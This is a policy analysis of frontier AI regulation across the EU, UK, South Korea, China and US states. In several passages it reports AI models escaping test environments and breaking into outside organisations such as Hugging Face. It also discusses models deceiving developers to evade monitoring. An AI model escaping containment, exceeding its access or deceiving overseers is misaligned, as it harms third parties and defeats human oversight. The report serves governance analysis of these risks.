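Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and restrict access to a model in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing to answer a formal request is itself an offence (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is lower than the GDPR's. The Commission must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and Luxembourg's fine against Amazon failed on this point.

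The Act gives these powers to the Commission alone, which avoids one of the GDPR's worst problems. Developers cannot choose their regulator by opening an office in Dublin, and national authorities do not have to agree on a decision. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, so it may have political reasons to be lenient with them. Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument of one critic, Leicht, who considers enforcement against these companies politically fragile.

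Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and few of them will still be among the most capable by then. TSCA's exemption for existing chemicals, by contrast, had no end date. The Commission also accepts that a developer may be unable to reconstruct everything about an old model's training data, provided the developer explains what is missing.

The AI Office may be limited more by its staffing than by its legal powers. The Commission put its workforce at more than 125 in 2025, but many of them fund research or promote European industry rather than supervise models. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.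 A small staff could learn through these channels about problems they would not find by reading developers' reports.

The most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several policy groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urge EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to check such declarations, for example about computing power and test results. The gaps that German scientists found in REACH registrations are a good reason to take this advice.

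The AI Act let the AI Office monitor and supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Digital Omnibus strengthened this power and extended it to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office is therefore responsible for ChatGPT as well as the OpenAI models behind it. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products and in some sensitive fields, such as law enforcement. If another company builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model.

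This arrangement gives one regulator oversight of both the model and the application when the same company controls both. An investigator who finds a fault in a chatbot can ask that company whether the fault began in training. Supervision remains divided when another company makes the application, so the two regulators will need to share what they know.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the advice they receive, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

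Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many had published only a cursory summary of their training data, or none. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests went to developers who had not published the required form or had ignored informal questions.

The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Virkkunen said in August that some providers had received no safety request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). If the Chinese companies answer, the EU will get information from developers that never signed the Code.

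Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. A company that ignores a first request receives a second, and can be fined if it ignores that too. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or order changes. This was a fast start compared with the GDPR's early years, but sending questions is the easiest part of enforcement, and the AI Office has not yet had to defend a decision in court.

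### The incidents during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its powers, Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

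Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk, the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what each company has since changed. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

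The Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

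### Whether the law covers a model in testing

According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the lab incidents raise the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act's duties apply to a provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Another article excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service.

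On a plain reading, therefore, a developer has no duties under this chapter while it is still testing an unreleased model. If an agent escapes and breaks into another company's computers, no one has supplied it to a customer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He considered it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

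The Commission takes a broader view. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but could do so once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Stanciuc says Commission officials may treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

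Several parts of the Act support the Commission's position. The duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life. A company that had released one version could therefore have duties while it tested the next. The exclusion for testing also doesn't cover tests "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose, not for an accidental break-in.

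A developer's own use of a model can also lead to the model being treated as placed on the market, as Pistillo (2025) sets out in detail in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. A model can do little work until its developer connects it to tools, which turns it into an AI system. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the Act's introductory text treats the model as placed on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. If OpenAI's staff in Dublin used an unreleased coding agent for their daily work, OpenAI's duties for the underlying model could begin before any public release.

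Pistillo acknowledges that this argument has limits. The same introductory text exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but does not define such research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, which treats small-scale scientific research more leniently than research to develop a product. Under this distinction, deliberately training a deceptive model to study deception would be scientific research, while using a model to make the next one cheaper to run would be product development. The line is hard to draw, because a discovery about deception may well be used in the next product.

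The argument from internal use also applies better to ordinary work than to testing. An agent that writes code for a company's engineers is plausibly in service, but a company tests an agent's capabilities because it has not yet decided how to use it. In a commentary on unreleased models, Zhang Ying (2026) describes the model that broke into Hugging Face as an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If that is right, the Commission cannot rely on a later release to bring the model under the Act.

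OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, but a company may report an incident out of caution without conceding that it had to. Both companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before 2 August 2026, when the penalties took effect, even though the duties had already applied for a year.

Scannell's reading is better for a model that its developer has only tested. The Commission's position is much stronger if the company had already released a version of the model or was using it for everyday work in Europe. The AI Office is still collecting the facts that would decide which situation applies, and the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the law.

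Even if the Commission wins, its theory leaves a timing gap. If the Act becomes enforceable only when a model escapes and affects the EU market, the AI Office cannot inspect the test environment or order the developer to improve it beforehand. The gap can last for months, or indefinitely if the model never leaves the laboratory. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and cites a 2026 estimate that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel has also warned that many incidents may go unreported, so the AI Office might not learn of an incident that would allow it to act.

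Other laws apply earlier in development. A drug company must send the FDA its plans before it tests a new drug on people, and the GDPR applies from the moment a developer collects personal data. California's SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The EU could start some duties at training or first internal use, at least for models above the computing threshold. A duty to secure the test environment would not require a finished model, though developers would object that they cannot document a model they are still changing.

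### Whether companies will apply the rules worldwide

Companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than making one that complies. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, a term they also use when foreign governments copy EU laws. The GDPR had both effects. Companies rebuilt the systems that stored people's data and recorded their consent, and then had little reason to keep weaker ones for other countries.

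Much of the work the AI Act requires is easier to divide between markets. A developer can sell the same model everywhere but send a full Model Report to EU regulators and disclose far less elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise this argument and point out that the expensive part, building the model, is already done. Documentation, training summaries and incident reports can all differ by market at little cost.

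Safety measures built into a model are harder to limit to the EU. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, or removes dangerous material from its training data, would have to train and test a second model to leave these measures out elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda's argument that the Code's safety measures all work at the level of the model, so signatories will treat the Code as a worldwide minimum. Protection against theft is even harder to limit to the EU, because thieves could copy a model from a server in Texas and use it against a European hospital.

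Iradukunda's argument is probably overstated for safeguards outside the model, such as the separate filters many developers use to block dangerous questions and answers. Developers could turn these filters off for customers in some countries. They could also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld from European users a version of Llama that could interpret images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The EU's influence depends on developers wanting European customers enough to accept the rules.

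A requirement can change how a company trains a model only if the company knows about it before training begins. Yet many of the issues that matter most to providers remain unclear, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). If a developer learns what the AI Office wants only while preparing its Model Report, adding a filter for Europe will be easier than retraining the model.

Christoph therefore thinks the EU should concentrate on making its paperwork useful to regulators in other countries. If every Model Report stated which version the developer had tested, what access the evaluators had and which methods they used, a regulator in Japan or Australia could rely on the results without repeating the tests. Companies would save money by preparing one report for all regulators. Governments could use the same evidence about models without adopting the EU's limits on risk, since each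 could still decide how much danger to accept.

Foreign governments have so far copied less of this chapter than of the GDPR. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they catalogued outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* doubts that the Act is well designed for export, and *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the EU has less influence abroad on AI than it had on online shops and social media. The Commission is seeking agreements through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to Uuk, Virkkunen argues that incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

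## Sector regulators and general-purpose AI in the United Kingdom, South Korea and elsewhere

The United Kingdom left the European Union before the AI Act and has passed no general AI law. Regulators for finance, medicine, broadcasting and other fields deal with AI under the laws they already enforce. Many other countries also rely on existing regulators. South Korea does this too, but it also has a general AI statute.

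### Five principles for existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government asked regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields. AI should be safe, secure and robust; it should be suitably transparent and explainable; it should be fair; someone should be accountable for it; and people should be able to contest its decisions and get redress. The principles gave regulators no new powers. The government expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to take the principles into account, but wanted to try the approach without one first.

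If a bank uses a language model to help decide who gets a loan, the Financial Conduct Authority can ask whether the bank treats its customers fairly, and the Information Commissioner can ask whether it uses their data lawfully. A rejected applicant who suspects racial discrimination can sue under the Equality Act. Data protection law and the Equality Act apply in every field, so the British approach is less sectoral than it sounds. But none of this would normally lead anyone to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

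The government also planned for central government officials to monitor risks across the economy, look for gaps between regulators, judge whether the approach was working and help companies that had to deal with several regulators. These officials were the plan's main protection against such gaps, but they could only advise.

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected in 2023 that large parts of the economy had no regulator able to apply the principles. For example, no regulator comprehensively monitors recruitment, and government departments that use AI to administer benefits often have no direct regulator. In *New rules?* (2024), Davies and Smakman developed the institute's case by examining how Britain regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions. They proposed keeping the existing regulators but giving them more powers and money, and giving the central functions and the government's AI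 testing institute a statutory basis.

Davies and Smakman also warned against telling regulators to promote innovation or growth alongside safety. In the fields they studied, these objectives could compromise safety work with little benefit to the public. They suggested an ombudsman because a person harmed by an AI system may not know which regulator to approach. Their evidence comes from three case studies, so it supports these proposals but doesn't show how well they would work for AI.

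Parliamentary committees were more sympathetic to the government's plan. In May 2024 the Commons science committee said the sectoral approach was right, but that the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators' powers proved inadequate (WiredGov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*). A Lords committee wanted the central teams to get funding faster and some regulators to have powers to investigate and impose sanctions (techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*).

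### A testing institute without compulsory powers

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has more than a hundred technical experts, who test what frontier models can do, try to defeat their safeguards, and measure how much more a person can do with a model than without one. This gives Britain a specialist body for the models themselves, which no sector regulator covers.

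No law requires developers to cooperate with the institute. It tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot order a company to change a model or delay a release. Leading developers agreed at a summit in November 2023 to allow testing before release, but in 2024 MPs found that the institute had been unable to access some of their models (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*).

The institute's access has since improved enough for it to produce some of the most detailed public evidence on frontier models. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had breached its hardest simulated computer network. The institute could publish that finding and warn ministers, but OpenAI still decided whether to sell the models.

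The institute's dependence on goodwill also affects the debate about new laws. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that officials fear creating a regulator could end the institute's early access to American models. That fear is reasonable, since companies may share less with a body that can punish them. It also shows that the present arrangement is weak, because a developer could withdraw access just when its model became most dangerous.

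### No AI bill by the end of 2026

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later, Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, according to *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee, made up of MPs from three parties, identified ten gaps.

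Developers have no legal duty to give the government access to a model, submit safety evidence before release, have their safety claims independently checked or report serious incidents. If someone finds a danger, the government lacks adequate power to halt the model's deployment, and the law does too little to protect whistleblowers or compensate victims. The committee also wanted controls on training and internal use, and stronger safeguards before a developer publishes a model's weights.

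The committee did not think one new law would be enough. It proposed narrow rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It left the government and Parliament to decide how much risk is acceptable, which they would have to do before any regulator could apply a release standard consistently.

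Ministers have not publicly agreed on how much to legislate. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee that all options remained under consideration. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed inspectors to enforce them. At first there were four inspectors for thousands of mills.

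Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was much more sceptical on 6 December. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) reported him as saying that Britain could not just "pass a law and these risks will go away". Reynolds opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release, and argued that Britain might lose access to the best models if it acted alone. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reported that he defended the existing approach. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

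Reynolds is right that Britain has less bargaining power than the EU. But the leading American developers still sell models in the EU under stricter rules, and a British law could accept the safety reports they already write for EU regulators. South Korea, which like Britain hosts no frontier developer, has imposed legal duties on the makers of the largest models. This undermines his claim that no single country could pass such a law, although the Korean law is too mild to show that developers would tolerate a strict one.

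### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Britain is one of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied between June and July 2026. The others include the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Five researchers searched statutes, official guidance, national strategies and bills for four kinds of provision:

- duties to assess risks to a whole sector or society
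- ways to test a model or system, or check claims about it
- prohibitions, and ways to detect breaches
- duties to report serious incidents

The study recorded whom each provision binds and how much legal force it has. It also recorded an absence whenever a full search found nothing, to distinguish countries without a rule from those nobody had examined. The resulting dataset has 382 provisions and 205 absences. A language model proposed most of the coding, a researcher checked every record against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each country. The study leaves out defence and court decisions. Its twenty jurisdictions cover many regions but are not a random sample, so its percentages describe only those jurisdictions.

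Only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding. The EU and Brazil have more than half of the binding ones, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Britain has 44 provisions, among the most of any jurisdiction, but only 12 are binding, and none of those imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. All 12 are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which cover matters such as harmful online content and AI tools for making images of child abuse.

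The 25 documents that each govern a single sector contain 97 provisions. Finance has the most, with 21, followed by digital services with 17, and others cover courts, elections and health. Twenty-five of the provisions apply to providers, and only four of those involve evaluating the model itself. Three of the four come from Singapore's health authorities and one from Britain's competition regulator, and none is enforceable. Every enforceable sectoral provision applies to a system already running inside a supervised organisation. This is strong evidence that sector regulators, at least in these jurisdictions, have so far barely regulated the models themselves.

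General rules on testing are not much stronger. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation in sixteen jurisdictions, but only six are binding. Ninety allow or require organisations to assess themselves, and thirty allow or require an independent assessor. Most of the provisions name a kind of test without giving a pass mark. Only two documents, the EU's Code of Practice and the British institute's description of its own methods, call for tests of whether a model helps people do something dangerous that they could not otherwise do.

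According to the study's abstract, no country outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI act as such a requirement. That article concerns certification, and companies that develop or provide high-impact AI only have to make an effort to obtain it, so the abstract's description is fairer.

### Why financial firms follow guidance

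A document's legal status can be a poor guide to its effect. The study by Schwab and colleagues includes five documents on AI in finance, from Britain, India, Israel, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. None is a statute, but the study classes 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable, meaning that the body that made the recommendation has powers over the firms.

A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor examines it regularly. If the supervisor publishes guidance on AI, the bank can expect questions about it at the next review. The supervisor can then use its existing powers over matters such as customer protection or the bank's ability to keep operating during a cyber-attack. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks losing its licence. A ministry that published the same advice for all businesses would not license or regularly examine most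 of them.

Financial supervision can also affect technology companies indirectly. Under the Emirati guidance, banks should have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, and a supplier that refuses may lose the bank as a customer. Britain can go further under a 2023 law that lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Financial regulators can then supervise the services those suppliers provide to the sector. But this power exists to keep banks and markets working, so it would not justify a general inquiry into a model's dangers.

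Guidance can have practical force outside finance too. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases requires suppliers of generative AI to pass checks before release and again after a major model update. Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies disclose their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but Chilean shopping sites now tell users when they are talking to a chatbot.

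These examples rest on a few interviews and reviews, and the study did not measure how often firms comply. Its classification of the financial guidance shows that supervisors could enforce it, but not whether they do. Guidance is also easier to withdraw than a statute because a new head of a regulator can do so without the legislature's approval.

### Reporting through another regime's channel

Sector regulators can save time by adding AI to reporting systems that firms already know instead of creating new ones, as regulators in India and Israel have done. India's computer emergency team requires organisations to report certain cyber incidents within six hours, and its guidelines now include attacks that use AI to exploit a weakness. Israel's money-laundering authority has told financial firms to file a report if they suspect that someone has used generative AI or a deepfake.

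But a reporting channel reused for AI usually keeps its original criteria for what to report. If a general-purpose model started giving unsafe instructions to factory engineers, tenants and patients, these channels might receive no reports. Even if several regulators received reports, nobody would be responsible for combining them.

Financial regulation offers a partial remedy, because some mature regimes require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause. An AI authority could do the same with reports from many sectors. To do so, it would need each report to name the model and version used in the product.

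In October the British government announced that it would consider how to report serious AI incidents and near misses through the regime of its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). It also wants to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities against AI systems that escape human control. Including near misses would be an advance, since no jurisdiction in the study legally requires anyone to report them.

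The plan's value will depend on who has to report. If the duty covers only essential services and their suppliers, a hospital might report an AI agent that had disrupted its computers, but a developer whose agent escaped from a test and broke into a software company might not have to report it. The government could fill this gap by placing a duty on developers of frontier models, but that would be close to the frontier AI law that Reynolds rejects.

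### South Korea's general law and its missing channel

South Korea's AI act, which took effect in January 2026, is the only law outside the EU in the study that applies across the economy and binds providers of general-purpose models. Under a decree, its heaviest duties apply only to systems that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, employ state-of-the-art technology and pose a sufficiently serious risk. Because a system must meet all three conditions and the computing threshold is ten times the EU's, a model can be subject to the EU's strictest rules but not to South Korea's.

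Companies above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life and send the results to the government. They must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Neither the act nor the decree requires a company to report a serious incident, so a developer could comply with the duty to monitor incidents without promptly telling the authorities about one. The law is horizontal and covers the model layer, but it omits one of the main ways a regulator learns that a model has failed.

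The financial supervisor's 2026 guidelines do ask financial companies to report immediately any AI incident that has happened or may happen and could threaten the wider financial system. Because they cover possible incidents, the guidelines are more demanding on this point than the EU's Code of Practice, under which a developer decides whether a near miss is important enough to affect its safety case. But the Korean guidelines are voluntary, and they set no penalty and no deadline in hours or days.

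If a fault in one model disrupted a bank's payments and a hospital's appointments on the same day, the bank would be expected under the guidelines to tell the financial supervisor if it feared wider damage. The AI act would not require the bank, the hospital or the developer to report the incident. A draft notification for developers above the computing threshold was out for consultation in summer 2026 and could close part of this gap. Its effect would depend on whether it set a trigger, a deadline and a consequence, and whether a hospital's report could reach the same officials.

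### China's separate rules and shared registry

China began with rules for particular kinds of algorithm, as the Carnegie Endowment described in 2023. The first set covered algorithms that recommend content, set prices or assign work. It required companies to spread "positive energy", avoid unfair price discrimination and not give delivery drivers excessive workloads. The second covered software that generates or alters images, sound and text, and required consent from people whose faces or voices the software manipulated. Separate rules allowed officials to set specific duties for each kind of algorithm, since a duty about drivers' workloads, for example, would be irrelevant to a deepfake program.

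The registry that both sets of rules share holds details such as the sources of an algorithm's training data and its possible security risks. Officials can learn about algorithms in many fields from one database, and a new rule can use the registry without setting up another. British regulators have no comparable shared record of the models behind the products they oversee. The registry is useful only if the filings are accurate and someone reads them. It also serves a government that uses AI rules to control information.

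In August 2023 China added rules for generative AI services that come much closer to regulating general-purpose models. Companies that offer these services to the public must use lawfully obtained training data. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and file with the registry. A technical standard published in 2024 lists 31 risks and calls for developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Most of the documents in Schwab and colleagues' study lack a pass mark of this kind. However, the standard mainly covers content such as political speech and discrimination, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass.

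China has continued to add separate rules, such as a requirement since September 2025 to label AI-generated content. It has also started to address AI in its general laws. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but leaves most of the detail to other rules. China still has no single AI statute like the EU's, though the Carnegie Endowment had suggested that the country's early AI regulations might become building blocks for a broader law, as earlier internet rules had for the Cybersecurity Law.

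The 2023 rules do not apply to an organisation that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train and test a model, or use it inside the company, before these rules require any assessment of it.

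## American laws aimed at frontier developers

Congress has not passed a general law on AI, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for companies that train the most powerful models. These laws are horizontal, since their duties apply whatever field the models are used in, but they bind very few companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies developing such systems at five to ten.

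### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a law that applies to developers based on characteristics of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research. The law would cover how the company trains, tests, guards and uses all its models. Their proposal keeps some rules on particular models and uses, but gives them a smaller role.

Critics of these laws object mainly to the computing threshold. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it that September. The same month OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it uses more computing power to answer a question, and so depends less on the computing power used in training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

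Legislators would also have to decide which operations to count when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, restarts a failed training run, or has a large model design a more efficient small one. If states decided differently, the same model could be covered in one state but not in another.

A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous capability, but developers would then have a reason not to test for such capabilities. Chemical companies similarly had little reason to run tests under the original Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA).

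Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that do not come from any single model. A rival government might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can be more dangerous together than apart, as when a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons works with a weaker model that has it.

One proposal compares AI developers to banks. Drug regulators can examine one product at a time because a pill seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Under the proposal, a developer might report at regular intervals on new capabilities in any of its models, so regulators would not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. That question was one of the main obstacles to approving models the way the FDA approves drugs.

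The sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. This threshold would spare start-ups and let the government concentrate its few experts on the largest developers.

A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to how governments should regulate small developers if dangerous capabilities spread to them. They argue that strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they favour making infrastructure more resistant to attack.

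A spending threshold has problems of definition too. The sample law counts only spending on research aimed at broad, human-like reasoning, and lawyers could argue about which projects qualify. But this should matter less than disputes over computing power, since a company that spends several billion dollars would exceed the threshold under almost any way of counting.

### Three similar state laws

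California was the first state to pass a law aimed at frontier developers, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that its duties were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's law much more closely. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026 through SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

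| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus audit results |
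| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The framework explains how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. Illinois defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A developer that publishes a framework must follow it, and can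 face a penalty if it does not.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. It can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but it must describe what type of information it removed and why. Smaller companies that cross the computing threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents.

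These laws only partly adopt Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. They regulate a company's conduct, including its security and internal governance, but apply only to companies that train a model above the computing threshold. Even for a company as large as OpenAI, the framework has to cover only models above that threshold, so the company could leave out a small but dangerous model, such as a more advanced o1-mini.

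The revenue test can also leave out a well-funded laboratory that spends billions of dollars on a frontier model before it has much to sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover such a laboratory, but the state laws would not require it to publish a safety framework until its revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million.

The main innovation is Illinois's audit requirement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to start looking for auditors before audits become mandatory in 2028. An auditor must have experience with frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must provide whatever access the audit reasonably requires. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Illinois law creates no system for designating and supervising auditors like the one the EU has for certifiers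 of medical devices.

The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements and examines its internal controls. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a company could pass its audit by following a framework that permits a great deal of risk. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar weakness, though the AI Office can reject a framework.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois caps a first fine at 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3%. Individuals cannot sue under the Illinois or New York laws, according to Wilson Sonsini, although California lets employees sue over retaliation for raising safety concerns. None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

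New York has assigned detailed rulemaking to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, so a sector regulator will supervise a law that covers every sector. The department is used to examining companies as a whole, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, but it will need staff who understand frontier models. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, which should help pay for such staff.

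### Models used only inside the company

All three laws cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. In Illinois, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the threshold. From 2028, it must explain in its framework how it reviews the risks before using a model extensively internally, and how it deals with the risk that the model will get around human oversight.

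Large developers in Illinois must also send the state's emergency management agency a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. California imposes a similar duty, and PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, describes quarterly reports in New York. These duties cover part of the period before release that the EU AI Act may miss.

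Illinois defines a serious incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke out of a test and into another company's computers, as happened in the summer of 2026, the developer might not have to report it unless someone was hurt or the agent had deceived the developer in this way. A duty to report within 72 hours is of little use to a regulator if it excludes most of the warnings that come before a disaster.

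### The June order on access before release

The federal government relies on voluntary tests, partnerships with companies and agencies' existing powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For example, the FDA can act on an AI medical device, and the FTC can act against a chatbot company that deceives its customers. These powers cover products and business practices but give neither agency a general mandate to test frontier models.

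In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order required officials to develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

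The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Developers and officials would choose the partners together, so that organisations such as power companies could strengthen their defences before wider release. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

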